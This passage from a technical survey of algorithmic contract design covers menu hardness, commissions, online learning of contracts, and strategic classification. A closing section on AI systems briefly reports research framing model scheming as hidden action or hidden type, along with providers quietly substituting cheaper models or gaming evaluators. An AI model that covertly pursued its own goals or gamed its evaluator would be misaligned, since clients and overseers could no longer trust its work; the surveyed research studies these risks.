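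The proof uses the problem of choosing the fewest towns in a road network so that every town is either chosen or next to a chosen one. Each town has at most three neighbours and becomes an outcome worth 1 to the principal. For every town there are two equally likely types of agent. One can produce the outcome of that town or any neighbour at a cost of 1/2, and the other can produce that town's outcome for free. The principal does best by paying 1/2 for some of the outcomes. To get all the costly types to work, she has to pay for a set of towns such that every town is in the set or next to a town in it. She wants the smallest such set because she wastes 1/2 on the free type in each town she pays for. With three towns in a row, paying for the middle one earns her 2/3, while paying for all three earns her 1/2.

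*Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* shows that menus are harder still. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best menu within any constant factor, even with only four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. In the proof, the types are points in a network, and each type would rather take a neighbour's contract and perform an almost worthless action than take its own contract. A menu can therefore be profitable only for a set of types in which no two are neighbours, and finding a large such set is hard.

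The table shows what is possible when one of the quantities stays fixed and the others grow. All the negative results assume that P ≠ NP.

| What stays fixed | Single contract | Menu | Menu of lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of types | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Nearly optimal in polynomial time |
| Number of outcomes | Polynomial time | No constant ratio, from four outcomes on | Nearly optimal in polynomial time |
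| Number of actions | No PTAS | No constant ratio | Nearly optimal in polynomial time |
| Nothing | No ratio much below the number of types | No constant ratio | Nearly optimal in polynomial time |

With a fixed number of outcomes, a single contract has a few payments, while a menu has a few for every type. The negative result for menus concerns approximation ratios. An algorithm can still come within any fixed absolute error of the best menu if the number of outcomes is fixed and all rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

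The last column concerns a principal who attaches a lottery over contracts to each type. The agent reports his type, she draws a contract from that type's lottery, and he sees it before he acts. In the example, the contract that pays 14 leaves the low-cost agent with 4, although 3 would be enough for him to turn down the high-cost agent's contract. The principal cannot simply cut the payment, because below 14 he would switch to medium work. But she can offer him a lottery in which a reward of 30 pays him 14 with probability 3/4 and 6 with probability 1/4. At 6 he does medium work and breaks even, and she keeps 17. The lottery gives him 3 on average and raises her overall average from 11 to 11.125. In a similar example by Alon and colleagues, a lottery raises the principal's utility from 19.75, the most any ordinary menu can earn, to 19.875.

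Lotteries make the problem easier because the principal chooses probabilities. Her expected utility and each type's expected utility from every lottery are linear in those probabilities, so the problem becomes a linear program, although a very large one.

The principal's expected payoff may have a limit that lotteries can approach but not reach. Suppose she must give one type of agent an expected gain of 1, and the only payment that other types cannot also collect is for the outcome of a free but useless action. If she always pays 1 for that outcome, he always takes the useless action, and she loses the 10 he would otherwise have produced. If she pays 100 with probability 1%, she loses only 0.1 on average, and if she pays 1,000 with probability 0.1%, she loses 0.01. She can always do better with a larger and rarer payment. The algorithm therefore takes an accuracy ε as input and finds a lottery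 whose payoff is within ε of the limit.

Probably few principals would use such a scheme. In the example, the principal earns 17 from the low-cost agent when the lottery selects the low payment and 16 when it selects the high one, so the agent has to trust the principal not to rig the draw. Even ordinary menus seem to be rare in some industries. A study of construction by Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis reports that builders and their clients mostly use simple fixed-price and cost-plus contracts instead.

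### Why one parameter does not make the problem easy

*A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that contracts do not follow the pattern seen in auctions, where problems with one private number per bidder are often easy when the general problem is hard. That pattern had given Alon and colleagues reason to hope they could extend their earlier results, an efficient algorithm for a fixed number of actions and an optimal rule for uniform costs.

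"A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design" converts any problem in which types differ in both costs and productivity into one in which types differ only in their cost per unit of effort. If the original problem has n actions, m outcomes and K types, the new one has Kn + 1 actions, m + 1 outcomes and K + 1 types. An algorithm whose contracts always earn the principal a fraction β of the optimum in the new problem can be turned into one whose contracts earn a fraction β − ε in the original, for any small ε. The result holds for single contracts and for menus of contracts.

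The construction gives each type his own copy of the actions. Because any agent can take any action, it has to make the copies meant for other types unattractive. It does this with numbers that grow and shrink exponentially.

Suppose success is worth 1, and effort costs one type of agent 1,000 per unit and another type 1 million. Action A succeeds once in a thousand times and takes just under a millionth of a unit of effort. Action B succeeds once in a million times and takes just under a trillionth of a unit. For the low-cost type, A costs slightly less than the 0.001 it yields on average. For the high-cost type, A would cost nearly 1, so only B is worthwhile. The low-cost type could also take B, but B yields only a thousandth as much as A. The construction then makes high-cost types so common that they matter as much to the principal as the others.

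The hardness results for general types therefore carry over. It is NP-hard to achieve an approximation ratio much below the number of types with a single contract, or any constant ratio with a menu. Both results hold even for regular distributions, in which the virtual cost never falls as the cost rises. They don't rule out the efficient algorithm for a fixed number of actions, because the conversion multiplies the number of actions by the number of types.

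The same exponential numbers can be used to answer a question that Guruganesh and colleagues had left open, whether a single contract always earns at least a constant fraction of what a menu earns. In their examples, the menu earned at most about twice as much. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) showed that for general types the ratio can grow with both the number of actions n and the logarithm of the number of types. Castiglioni and colleagues proved that with one parameter the worst ratio is of order n.

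In their construction, each type has a worthwhile action that can produce his own particular signal. He also has a slightly more costly action that can produce every signal but earns the principal no more. A menu of contracts pays each type only for his own signal. A single contract would have to pay for all the signals, so each type would take the more costly action to collect all the payments.

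Castiglioni and colleagues also showed that the difficulty disappears when there is one parameter, payments may be negative, and no action's outcome probabilities are a linear combination of those of other actions. Under these conditions, some single contract is as good as any menu, even a menu of lotteries, and an algorithm finds it in polynomial time. The principal can choose outcome payments that give each action any expected payment she likes, as if she could see the actions and post a price for each. This is impossible in the two-type example, because the outcome probabilities of medium work are the average of those of light and heavy work, so its expected payment is always halfway between theirs.

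### What a commission can guarantee

Since good contracts are hard to compute, the guarantees for linear contracts matter more than with a known type. The best share is still easy to find, because the principal only needs to check each type's critical values. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that if K equally likely types have the same costs but different productivity, the best linear contract earns at least a fraction of order 1/(n log K) of the highest welfare, and that no better bound is possible.

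The logarithm comes from bounding how much each type adds to average welfare when he moves from one action to the next more costly one. A type takes this step when his share of the extra reward covers the extra cost, so the types with the largest extra reward take it first. When the kth type takes it, the principal keeps part of the extra reward from k types, and each of the earlier types adds at least as much as the kth. The kth type's step therefore adds at most 1/k of her best profit to average welfare. Adding these bounds over the K types gives 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which grows like log K, and there are n − 1 steps. With five actions and 100 types, the ratio is at most about 22.

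If costs also differ between types, the argument fails because the extra cost of a step is no longer the same for every type. The problem is then equivalent to one with a single type and (n − 1)K + 1 actions, and the earlier bound for linear contracts gives a ratio of 401. This bound is weak, but Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti argued in another of the 2021 papers that linear contracts offer the best guarantees a polynomial-time algorithm can give.

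A menu of linear contracts does no better than a single one, because every agent would choose the largest share. *The Power of Menus in Contract Design* shows that a menu of lotteries over shares can earn the principal more than any single share. This is possible because an agent's utility is convex in his share, so he prefers a lottery between two shares to their average, and how strongly he prefers it depends on his type.

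A commission can do much better than these worst-case guarantees when there is substantial uncertainty about the agent. With costs uniform between 0 and 12 in the example, the optimal rule gave each type the action with the highest expected reward minus twice its cost. An agent who gets half the reward maximizes half the expected reward minus his cost, so he chooses the same action. A 50% commission therefore implements the optimal rule, and since the highest-cost type gains nothing from it, no menu earns more. The principal gets about 3.42, half of the highest possible welfare of 6.85. The same calculation gives exactly half for any list of actions, as long as costs are uniform from zero and the highest-cost type is not worth hiring.

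In 2023 Alon, Dütting, Yingkai Li and Talgam-Cohen showed more generally that linear contracts are nearly optimal whenever the principal is uncertain enough about the agent's cost per unit of effort. This gives a Bayesian reason for using commissions, which Holmström and Milgrom had doubted could be found. But if nearly all the probability is on one cost, the principal is almost back in the model with a known type, where a commission can do badly. Without any assumption about the distribution, the 2023 paper's bound is again a ratio of order n.

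### Several principals, one agent

A menu lets one principal deal with many possible agents. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1986) introduced the common agency model for the reverse case, in which several principals depend on the same agent. The agent's one action affects them all, so principals who want different actions compete to influence him.

Ron Lavi and Elisheva Shamash proposed VCG contracts for this setting. The principals report what they would gain, and each one's payment depends on the others' reports, as in the VCG mechanism. The contracts are meant to get the principals to report honestly and the agent to take the action with the highest welfare. Lavi and Shamash assumed that the principals can see the action. With Alon and Talgam-Cohen, they later extended the idea to hidden actions and found a conflict between limited liability for the agent and a guarantee that no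 principal loses by taking part.

Covering the agent's cost can conflict with that guarantee, even when the action is visible. Suppose careful work costs the agent 3 and is worth 4 to one principal and 2 to another. The work is efficient because its total value, 6, exceeds its cost. Under the usual VCG formula, the principal who values it at 4 pays 1, because without her the work would not be worth doing, and doing it leaves the other principal and the agent with a combined 2 − 3 = −1. The other principal pays nothing, because the work would be worth doing without her. The agent would therefore get 1 for work that costs him 3. Higher charges could cover his cost, but a principal's extra charge cannot depend on her own report, so one with little to gain might pay more than the work is worth to her.

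Principals with a common goal can avoid this competition. In *Contracts with Cooperating Principals*, Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena (2026) study principals who each have a project with the same agent, such as hospitals that share an ambulance company. The agent chooses a separate action for each project. The principals share the outcomes and design a joint contract to maximize their total utility.

Suppose each project earns 10 if it succeeds. It always succeeds if the agent works on it, which costs him 1, and succeeds half the time if he does not. A principal acting alone has to pay 2 for success, so two principals acting separately pay 4 in total. If they act together, they can instead pay 8/3 if both projects succeed and nothing otherwise. The agent then gains 2/3 whether he works on both or on neither, and less if he works on only one. Ten principals acting together could pay about 10.01 if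 all ten projects succeed, instead of 20, because if the agent neglected them all, the chance of all ten succeeding would be only 1 in 1,024.

Bhaskar and colleagues proved that, in general, principals who cooperate on enough identical projects can capture nearly all of the welfare, because they can infer quite accurately from the pooled outcomes what the agent did. Even two identical principals can sometimes cooperate to multiply their utility by nearly n, the number of actions for each project. The factor can never exceed n, because a principal acting alone can already get 1/n of the welfare with a linear contract. If the principals use only linear contracts, they gain nothing by cooperating, because each can pay her own share separately.

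Computing the best joint contract takes time polynomial in the number of principals if the projects are identical and of a fixed size, because only the number of projects with each outcome matters. Ten projects with three outcomes each have 59,049 possible combinations of outcomes but only 66 possible counts. If the projects differ, the problem is NP-hard even when each has only three actions and three outcomes. The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list multiply to a given target. Finding the best contract is still hard even if it pays for only one combination of outcomes.

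The principals may not want their payments to depend heavily on one another's outcomes. If the others' outcomes can change each principal's payment by only a small fixed amount, cooperation gains the principals little. If they can change it by a small percentage, the gain can still be nearly a factor of n, because a small percentage of a large payment can be a large sum.

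## Learning a contract from experience, 2014–2026

A principal who designs a menu needs to know what each type of agent can do and how common each type is. A company that posts thousands of small tasks on a crowdsourcing platform may know neither, but it can adjust its payments as results come in. In *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan (2014) treated this as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, so he has to divide his plays between testing machines and using the one that has paid best so far. The principal chooses among contracts in the same way. In every round, she posts a contract, and a new agent of random type arrives and takes the action he likes best. She sees the outcome, but not the agent's type or action, or what a different contract would have produced.

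Theorists measure her success by regret. If the best fixed contract earns U* per round on average and she posts the contracts t¹, t², …, tˢ over S rounds, her regret is

S · U* − Σ E[U(tⁱ)],

summed over the S rounds. Rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1 in these models. Regret of S^(2/3) over a million rounds is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 per round, while regret of S^(5/6) is 100,000, an average loss of 0.1.

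### Zooming in on promising contracts

The simplest method is to pick a grid of contracts and run a standard bandit algorithm on it. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm scores each contract by its average earnings so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each trial of that contract. It then posts the contract with the highest score, which favors contracts that have earned well or have had few trials. With K contracts, regret against the best contract on the grid is of order √(KS), up to logarithmic factors. A finer grid is more likely to include good contracts but takes longer to explore.

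Ho and colleagues use an adaptive grid. They describe a contract by its increments, the extra payment for each step up in the quality of the outcome, so the possible contracts form a cube. The algorithm starts with the whole cube as one cell and tries only two contracts in it, the corner with the smallest increments and the corner with the largest. Once the cell's size creates more uncertainty about its value than chance does, the algorithm splits the cell in half along every dimension. It tries promising cells more often, so the grid becomes fine only around good contracts.

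To do this, the algorithm has to estimate how much the contracts within a cell can differ. Ho and colleagues assume first-order stochastic dominance, which means that of any two effort levels, one is at least as likely as the other to reach every level of quality. Larger increments then raise both the expected reward and the expected payment. Suppose one corner of a cell yields a reward of 0.4 for a payment of 0.1, and the other yields 0.5 for 0.2. Every contract in the cell then yields a reward between 0.4 and 0.5 for a payment between 0.1 and 0.2, so the principal earns between 0.2 and 0.4.

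In their main example, workers choose between high and low effort, and their costs vary smoothly. Over S rounds, zooming has regret of order S^(3/5), while no evenly spaced grid can guarantee better than S^(3/4). For a million rounds, that is about 4,000 compared with 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, zooming did at least as well as the fixed grids, and much better when the grid was too fine. However, a principal who knew the number of rounds and chose her spacing well could do about as well with a fixed grid.

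The method also assumes few outcomes and payments that never fall as quality improves, and it is measured only against a given list of candidate contracts. Ho and colleagues could not say in general how much better a contract outside the list might be. The difference can be large, because a tiny change in payment can make the agent switch to another action.

### The safe side of a commission

For linear contracts, this difference is easy to bound. In the running example, the agent switches to action 3 at a share of 0.5, which earns the principal 3. A share of 0.51 earns her 2.94, but 0.49 earns her only 2.04 because the agent goes back to action 2. A higher share never leads the agent to a less rewarding action, so if rewards are at most 1, a share that is ε too high costs the principal at most ε. A grid with spacing ε always contains a share that is at most ε above the best one.

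Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, used this to learn linear contracts with regret of order S^(2/3) over S rounds. The principal loses up to εS by using the grid and about √(S/ε) by exploring its 1/ε shares. These losses are equal at ε = S^(−1/3). The paper's explicit bound is 2S^(2/3)(ln S)^(1/3), which is about 48,000 for a million rounds, or less than 0.05 per round. It holds for any number of actions and outcomes.

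No algorithm can improve on the exponent 2/3. In an equal-revenue instance with about 1/ε critical shares, lowering the cost of one action slightly can make one of these shares earn the principal ε more. She must try a share about 1/ε² times to detect a difference of ε, so she needs about 1/ε³ rounds to find the best share. Until then she loses ε in most rounds. Over S = 1/ε³ rounds, her regret is therefore of order εS = S^(2/3).

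Posted prices have the same rate, which goes back to Kleinberg and Leighton (2003). A buyer who offers a price to a stream of sellers with unknown costs loses at most ε on each purchase if she offers ε too much, but may miss the purchase if she offers too little. For a seller who posts prices, it is safer to err below the best price. Buying at a posted price is a linear contract with two outcomes, sale and no sale, in which the principal can see the agent's choice, and the exponent is the same when she cannot see it.

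If all sellers had the same cost, the buyer could find it quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible costs. But Zhu and colleagues showed that learning a contract has the slower rate even when all agents are identical. An agent with many actions can become slightly more likely to succeed each time his share rises, just as a higher price attracts a few more sellers from a varied population.

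### Why general contracts take longer to learn

With a separate payment for each outcome, overpaying is no longer always safe. The optimal contract in the running example, (0, 0, 3), earns the principal 3.5. If she pays 0.01 too much for the best outcome, she loses less than 0.01, but if she overpays by the same amount for the middle outcome, the agent switches to action 2 and she earns only 2.495.

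Zhu and colleagues found one way to adjust a contract that is always safe, which is to raise every payment by the same small fraction of what the principal keeps from that outcome. Under (0, 0, 3) she keeps 0, 1 and 4, so a fraction of 1% gives the contract (0, 0.01, 3.04), which earns her 3.465. With this fraction, she never loses more than 1% of her expected profit. The agent now receives his old payment plus 1% of what she kept under the old contract, so he changes his action only if the new one has a higher expected value of what she kept.

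A grid must contain a contract in almost exactly this direction from the optimum, but the principal does not know where the optimum is. If she moves a distance of about ε, the guarantee can fail when she is off to the side by more than about ε². Covering all directions this finely takes on the order of (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts for m outcomes, which gives regret of order S^(1−1/(2m+1)), or S^(10/11) with five outcomes.

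In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (September 2026), Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong settled the exponent. They showed that for any fixed number m of outcomes, the best possible regret is of order S^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. With five outcomes, the exponent is 5/6.

Their algorithm searches over different coordinates. Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which actions are best for the agent, so only m − 1 payment differences matter. Ai and colleagues add the probability of each outcome under the contract to the corresponding payment difference. The idea is easiest to see for a share in the running example if the project earns either 7 or nothing, so that actions 2 and 3 succeed with probabilities 4/7 and 6/7.

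| Share | Probability of success | Sum | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.57 | 1.06 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 3 |
| 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 2.94 |

The shares 0.49 and 0.50 have very different sums even though they are close together. Contracts with similar sums have similar payments and outcome probabilities, so the principal earns similar amounts from them. This holds for any number of outcomes because the agent's response to a change in payments never shifts the probabilities against that change.

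The principal does not know the probabilities, so she cannot compute the contract with a given sum. Ai and colleagues run a separate procedure for each point on a grid of sums. Each starts by paying nothing and adjusts the payments after each outcome to move the sum of payments and probabilities toward its target. A UCB rule selects which procedure to use next. There are about (1/ε)^(m−1) procedures, and balancing εS against the loss from exploring them gives the exponent m/(m + 1).

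The lower bound extends the argument for linear contracts. A small improvement can now lie in any of about (1/ε)^(m−1) regions, and checking each takes about 1/ε² rounds, so the principal needs about (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds to reduce her average loss to ε. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Contracts | Regret | Rounds for an average loss of 0.1 | Rounds for an average loss of 0.01 |
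|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, any number of outcomes | S^(2/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| General, 2 outcomes | S^(2/3) | 1,000 | 1 million |
| General, 3 outcomes | S^(3/4) | 10,000 | 100 million |
| General, 5 outcomes | S^(5/6) | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| General, 10 outcomes | S^(10/11) | 100 billion | 10²² |

The constants can be large. With five outcomes and ε = 0.1, the grid of Ai and colleagues has about 13 million points, so using each procedure once would take more than the million rounds in the table.

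A platform that grades work on five levels instead of three can write better contracts, but at these rates it needs, in the worst case, a hundred times as many rounds to learn one to within 0.1. Linear contracts have less of an advantage than the table suggests, because their regret is measured against the best linear contract, which may be worse than the optimal contract.

Zhu and colleagues gave an older lower bound of order S^(1−1/(m+2)), which Dütting and colleagues repeat in their 2026 introduction. For five outcomes the exponent would be 6/7, higher than the 5/6 that Ai and colleagues achieve. Part of the discrepancy arises because the older proof leaves the null outcome out of m. Ai and colleagues also found a gap in that proof for more than two outcomes. The proof lowers the cost of one action and assumes that the agent then chooses this action throughout a box-shaped set of contracts.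 But near one corner of the box, the action falls short on several payments at once, and the agent prefers another action because the total shortfall exceeds the single cost reduction. The new proof uses regions in which the total shortfall is smaller than the cost reduction. The main conclusion of Zhu and colleagues, that the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, still holds.

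### When structure helps

In the hard instances of Zhu and colleagues, the agent's number of actions is exponential in m. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Contracts*, showed that the barrier disappears if the number of actions n is a small constant. The contracts for which a given action is the agent's best choice form a region with flat sides, where the principal's utility is linear in the payments. She can therefore find a good contract once she knows roughly where the regions are.

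The principal cannot see the agent's action, so the algorithm posts the same contract many times and estimates the probability of each outcome. If two contracts produce nearly the same estimates, it treats them as inducing the same action. It then searches for the borders between regions of contracts that induce different actions, and restarts whenever it finds new behaviour. Sometimes it groups two similar actions together, but this does little harm because adding a small share of the reward to a nearly incentive-compatible contract makes it exactly incentive-compatible at little cost to the principal.

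The resulting regret is of order mⁿS^(4/5), so the exponent no longer depends on the number of outcomes. But the factor mⁿ can be large. With five outcomes and three actions it is 125, and the bound is smaller than S only after about 30 billion rounds. The exponent 4/5 is also only slightly better than 5/6, so the theorem matters mainly for problems with many outcomes and very few actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) goes further by limiting agents to two actions. In one of its examples, learning a good contract amounts to finding the right threshold.

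A restriction on the probabilities can help even if there are many actions. In 2024, Yurong Chen and coauthors proved that a polynomial number of rounds is enough under first-order stochastic dominance and the concavity condition CDFP, a form of diminishing returns to effort. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) suggests why. Under diminishing returns, the agent's effort rises continuously with his share, so the principal can use simple commissions to observe the whole range of effort levels, then use linear programming to find a better contract. Without diminishing returns, there may be actions that the agent never chooses under any simple commission, and the principal may have to search a huge space of contracts to discover them. Dütting and colleagues list as an open problem whether the monotone likelihood ratio property would also be enough.

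All these results assume that an agent's response to a contract stays the same over time. That is reasonable on a platform where a different worker takes each task. But an agent who expects to return might work badly on purpose to get better terms later. Ai and colleagues treat repeated contracts with a single agent who is also learning as a separate problem.

### Learning from a sample of agents

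A principal may instead have records of past agents. In *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, each record contains an agent's full type, meaning the cost of each action and the probability that it produces each outcome. The principal picks the contract that would have earned her the most from the recorded agents and offers it to new ones. This contract may overfit, doing well on the sample only by luck. The more flexible the class of contracts she chooses from, the larger the sample has to be.

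Pseudo-dimension measures this flexibility. The class shatters a set of types if we can fix a target for the principal's utility from each type so that, for every subset, some contract in the class meets the targets for the types in the subset and misses all the others. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set of types that the class can shatter.

A counting argument shows that this number is small for linear contracts. Suppose each type has at most c critical values. Between critical values, the principal's utility falls as the share rises, so it can drop below the target at most once, and it can rise to the target again only at a critical value. As the share goes from 0 to 1, each type therefore switches between meeting and missing its target at most 2c + 1 times, so k types produce at most k(2c + 1) + 1 different patterns. Shattering requires all 2ᵏ patterns, so k can grow at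 most logarithmically in c. Feldman reports that this rate is exact.

The required number of samples is of order

(1/ε²)(d + ln(1/δ)),

where d is the pseudo-dimension, ε the loss the principal will accept and δ the probability of a larger loss. The table applies this to an agent who can combine 50 actions, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, leaving out the constant factor.

| Rewards | Critical values, at most | Pseudo-dimension, at most | Samples |
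|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50 | 9 | 5,400 |
| Gross substitutes | 1,275 | 15 | 7,800 |
| Submodular | About 10¹⁵ | 56 | 24,000 |

Even when there are too many critical values to list, the sample size therefore rises less than fivefold. The principal can remove the dependence on critical values by rounding shares up to multiples of 0.05. Because overshooting is safe, rounding lowers her payoff by at most another 0.05, and it leaves only 21 contracts, which can shatter at most four types.

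For general contracts with payments between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to m, rather than exponentially. If payments have no upper limit, no finite number of samples is enough, even though the pseudo-dimension is about the same. Bacchiocchi and colleagues proved a similar result for learning from outcomes, where the best contract may depend on a payment larger than any the principal has tried.

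Repeated contracting shows the same contrast. If the principal learns each agent's type after the round, her regret for general contracts is of order √(mS). With m = 5 outcomes and S = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 2,200, compared with 100,000 when she sees only outcomes. Most of the regret therefore comes from learning what agents' actions do, rather than which agents are in the population. But few principals have records of agents' types, because a type includes the costs and outcome probabilities of actions that the agent never took. In practice, someone would first have to estimate these from outcomes.

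Neural networks offer another way to learn from samples. *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks* (2023), by Tonghan Wang, Paul Dütting and coauthors, proposed a network for designing nearly optimal contracts that can represent jumps in the principal's utility. A standard network computes a continuous function, which smooths over the jumps. This is a serious flaw because the best contracts tend to lie at the jumps. Theoretical work in the following years handled the jumps without a network, either by mapping the regions between them or, as Ai and colleagues did, by changing the coordinates.

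## Contracts for classifiers and AI systems, 2019–2026

A teacher who announces how she will grade a course is much like a principal who posts a contract. She sees test and homework scores but not how her students earned them, and the students will do whatever raises their grades. Dütting and colleagues therefore count exams and credit scores among the applications of contract theory, although no money changes hands. They also name a newer application, paying an AI agent for its work.

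### Grades that make students study

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, presented at a conference in 2019, asked when a scoring rule can steer effort into real improvement instead of gaming. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator sees only features, such as test scores, and the value of feature i is

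Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢxⱼ),

where xⱼ is the effort spent on action j, αⱼᵢ is how much that effort adds to the feature, and fᵢ is an increasing function without increasing returns. The evaluator announces a rule that turns the features into a score, and the agent maximizes his score.

In the paper's main example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. If an hour of studying adds 2 points each to the test and the homework, while an hour of either kind of cheating adds 3 points to one of them, then cheating raises either mark faster. But the grade depends on both marks, and the teacher chooses their weights.

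| Weight on the test | Grade points per hour of studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Student's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copies homework |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Studies |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheats on the test |

Any weight between 1/3 and 2/3 makes him study. If cheating added 5 points an hour, no weight would work. He could replace each hour of studying with 0.4 hours of each kind of cheating, get the same marks, and have 0.2 hours left to raise them further. In general, the teacher can get him to spend all his time studying if and only if the cheating needed to match an hour of study takes at least an hour. With the original numbers, that cheating takes 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 hours.

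Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a similar test works for any number of actions and features. If some rule that rewards higher features induces the desired effort, then a weighted sum of the features does too, and an algorithm finds the weights in polynomial time. The proof uses linear programming duality, which Hermalin and Katz had used for contracts. When an evaluator would accept many different divisions of effort, finding the best one she can induce is NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time if only a fixed number of actions are acceptable to her.

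Unlike a payment, a high grade costs the teacher nothing, so she doesn't have to weigh the value of the work against the cost of inducing it. She only has to work out which behaviour she can induce.

*Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020), by Tal Alon and coauthors, studies several agents who face the same rule but whose effort affects the features differently. A rule that works for all of them is harder to find, and a weighted sum of the features is no longer always enough. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and the homework. One student gains 5 points an hour from cheating on the test and 3 from copying homework, and another gains 3 and 5. The first studies only if the test's weight is between 1/3 and 0.4, and the second only if it is between 0.6 and 2/3. No weighting makes both study, but grading each student by the lower of their two marks does.

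*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) models agents who want only to pass the classifier with reasonably high probability, and who may not fully understand the classifier or how their actions affect the features.

### Paying for text by its quality

AI companies usually charge for text by the token, a word or part of a word. A company that has agreed on a price per token earns more if it quietly uses a cheaper model. A hospital that wants the company's best model to summarize medical notes may not notice the switch, because even the best model sometimes writes a poor summary. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) treated this as a hidden-action problem and designed contracts to solve it.

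The company is the agent, and its actions are the models it could run. The outcome is the score that an automatic evaluator gives the text. For computer code, the evaluator can run pass-or-fail tests. For conversation, another language model can grade each answer from 1 to 10. The contract sets a payment for each score. The client knows from past data how often each model gets each score. She doesn't know what the models cost to run, only that the best one costs at most b more than the cheapest. Saig and colleagues call a contract cost-robust if it makes the company use the best model for any costs within that limit.

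Suppose the best model's code passes 80% of the time, a cheaper model's passes 50% of the time, and the best model costs the company b more to use. If the client pays t for code that passes, using the best model earns the company an extra 0.3t on average. To cover the extra cost, the client has to pay t = b/0.3, or about 3.33b.

The contract resembles a statistical test of which model wrote the code, where payment means concluding that it was the best one. The contract pays for the cheaper model with probability 0.5 (a false positive) and fails to pay for the best model with probability 0.2 (a false negative). Saig and colleagues proved that, for any number of models and scores, optimal cost-robust contracts correspond to optimal tests.

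- The lowest possible maximum payment is b/(1 − R), where R is the smallest achievable sum of the two error rates. Here R = 0.7.
- The lowest possible expected payment is b/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the smallest achievable ratio of false positives to true positives. Here ρ = 0.5/0.8, and the client pays 2.67b on average.

If there are several cheaper models, R and ρ refer to the one that is hardest to distinguish from the best model using the test. The second formula is the likelihood-ratio formula for the basic model, Δ/(1 − 1/ℓ), with the bound b in place of a known difference in cost.

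A contract can still work with an unreliable evaluator, but it costs more. If the evaluator in the example gave the wrong verdict on one program in five, the best model would pass 68% of the time and the cheaper one would still pass 50% of the time, so the client would have to raise the payment for a pass from 3.33b to 5.56b.

Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, estimating costs from the models' energy use. The table compares a client who knows only the bound with one who knows the costs, under contracts in which pay may never fall as the score rises.

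| Task | What the client minimizes | Increase from not knowing costs |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 974 simple programming problems | Any of the three below | 14.9% |
| HumanEval, 164 programming problems | Any of the three below | 14.7% |
| MT-Bench, 80 conversations graded by GPT-4 | Expected payment | 15%, from $4.19 to $4.82 per million tokens |
| MT-Bench | Maximum payment | 7.6%, from $6.16 to $6.63 |
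| MT-Bench | Standard deviation of payments | 6.7% |

(Saig and colleagues report 1.7% for the maximum payment, but the dollar amounts they give imply 7.6%.)

The MBPP problems are easier than those in HumanEval, yet good work on them costs the client more. All three models do well on easy problems, so a pass is weaker evidence of which one wrote the code. On MT-Bench, the contract with the lowest maximum payment pays nothing for the lowest score, a bonus for the highest and a fixed amount for everything in between. The contract with the lowest expected payment pays only for the highest score, which could put off a company that dislikes risk.

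These percentages measure only the extra amount the client pays because it does not know the costs. The company also earns a rent, as agents usually do under limited liability. In the example, the client pays an average of 2.67b to get a model that costs at most b more than the cheapest. A more serious limitation is that the company can choose only which model to run. A real company could also train a cheap model to score well with the evaluator without producing better text. Saig and colleagues suggest extending their framework to larger sets of actions and acknowledge that benchmark prompts are much less varied than real ones.

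### AI agents that delegate to one another

An AI agent can be a principal too, when it hands parts of its task to other agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that this creates the usual problem of hidden information. A supervising model can't easily check everything its subagents have read or done, because it can take in only a limited amount of text and their reasoning may be hidden or misleading. Rauba and colleagues also apply the standard categories to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. They treat a model that secretly works against its principal now as a case of hidden action, and one that hides its goals until people trust it with more power as a case of hidden type. The paper does not work out a contract that would deter either kind.

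*Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) adapts Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to a designer who prompts several copies of one language model and combines their answers. The prompt acts as the scoring rule and the allotted computing time as the effort budget. The designer can describe what she wants only in coarse terms, just as the teacher in the original model can grade only what she sees.

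Suppose she wants a reading list of specialized papers on two subjects. A specialized paper scores 3 on its own subject, and a general survey scores 2 on each. If she asks one copy for a list covering both subjects, it returns surveys, because they score better than any mixture of specialized papers. If she asks a separate copy about each subject, both return specialized papers, and she can merge the lists.

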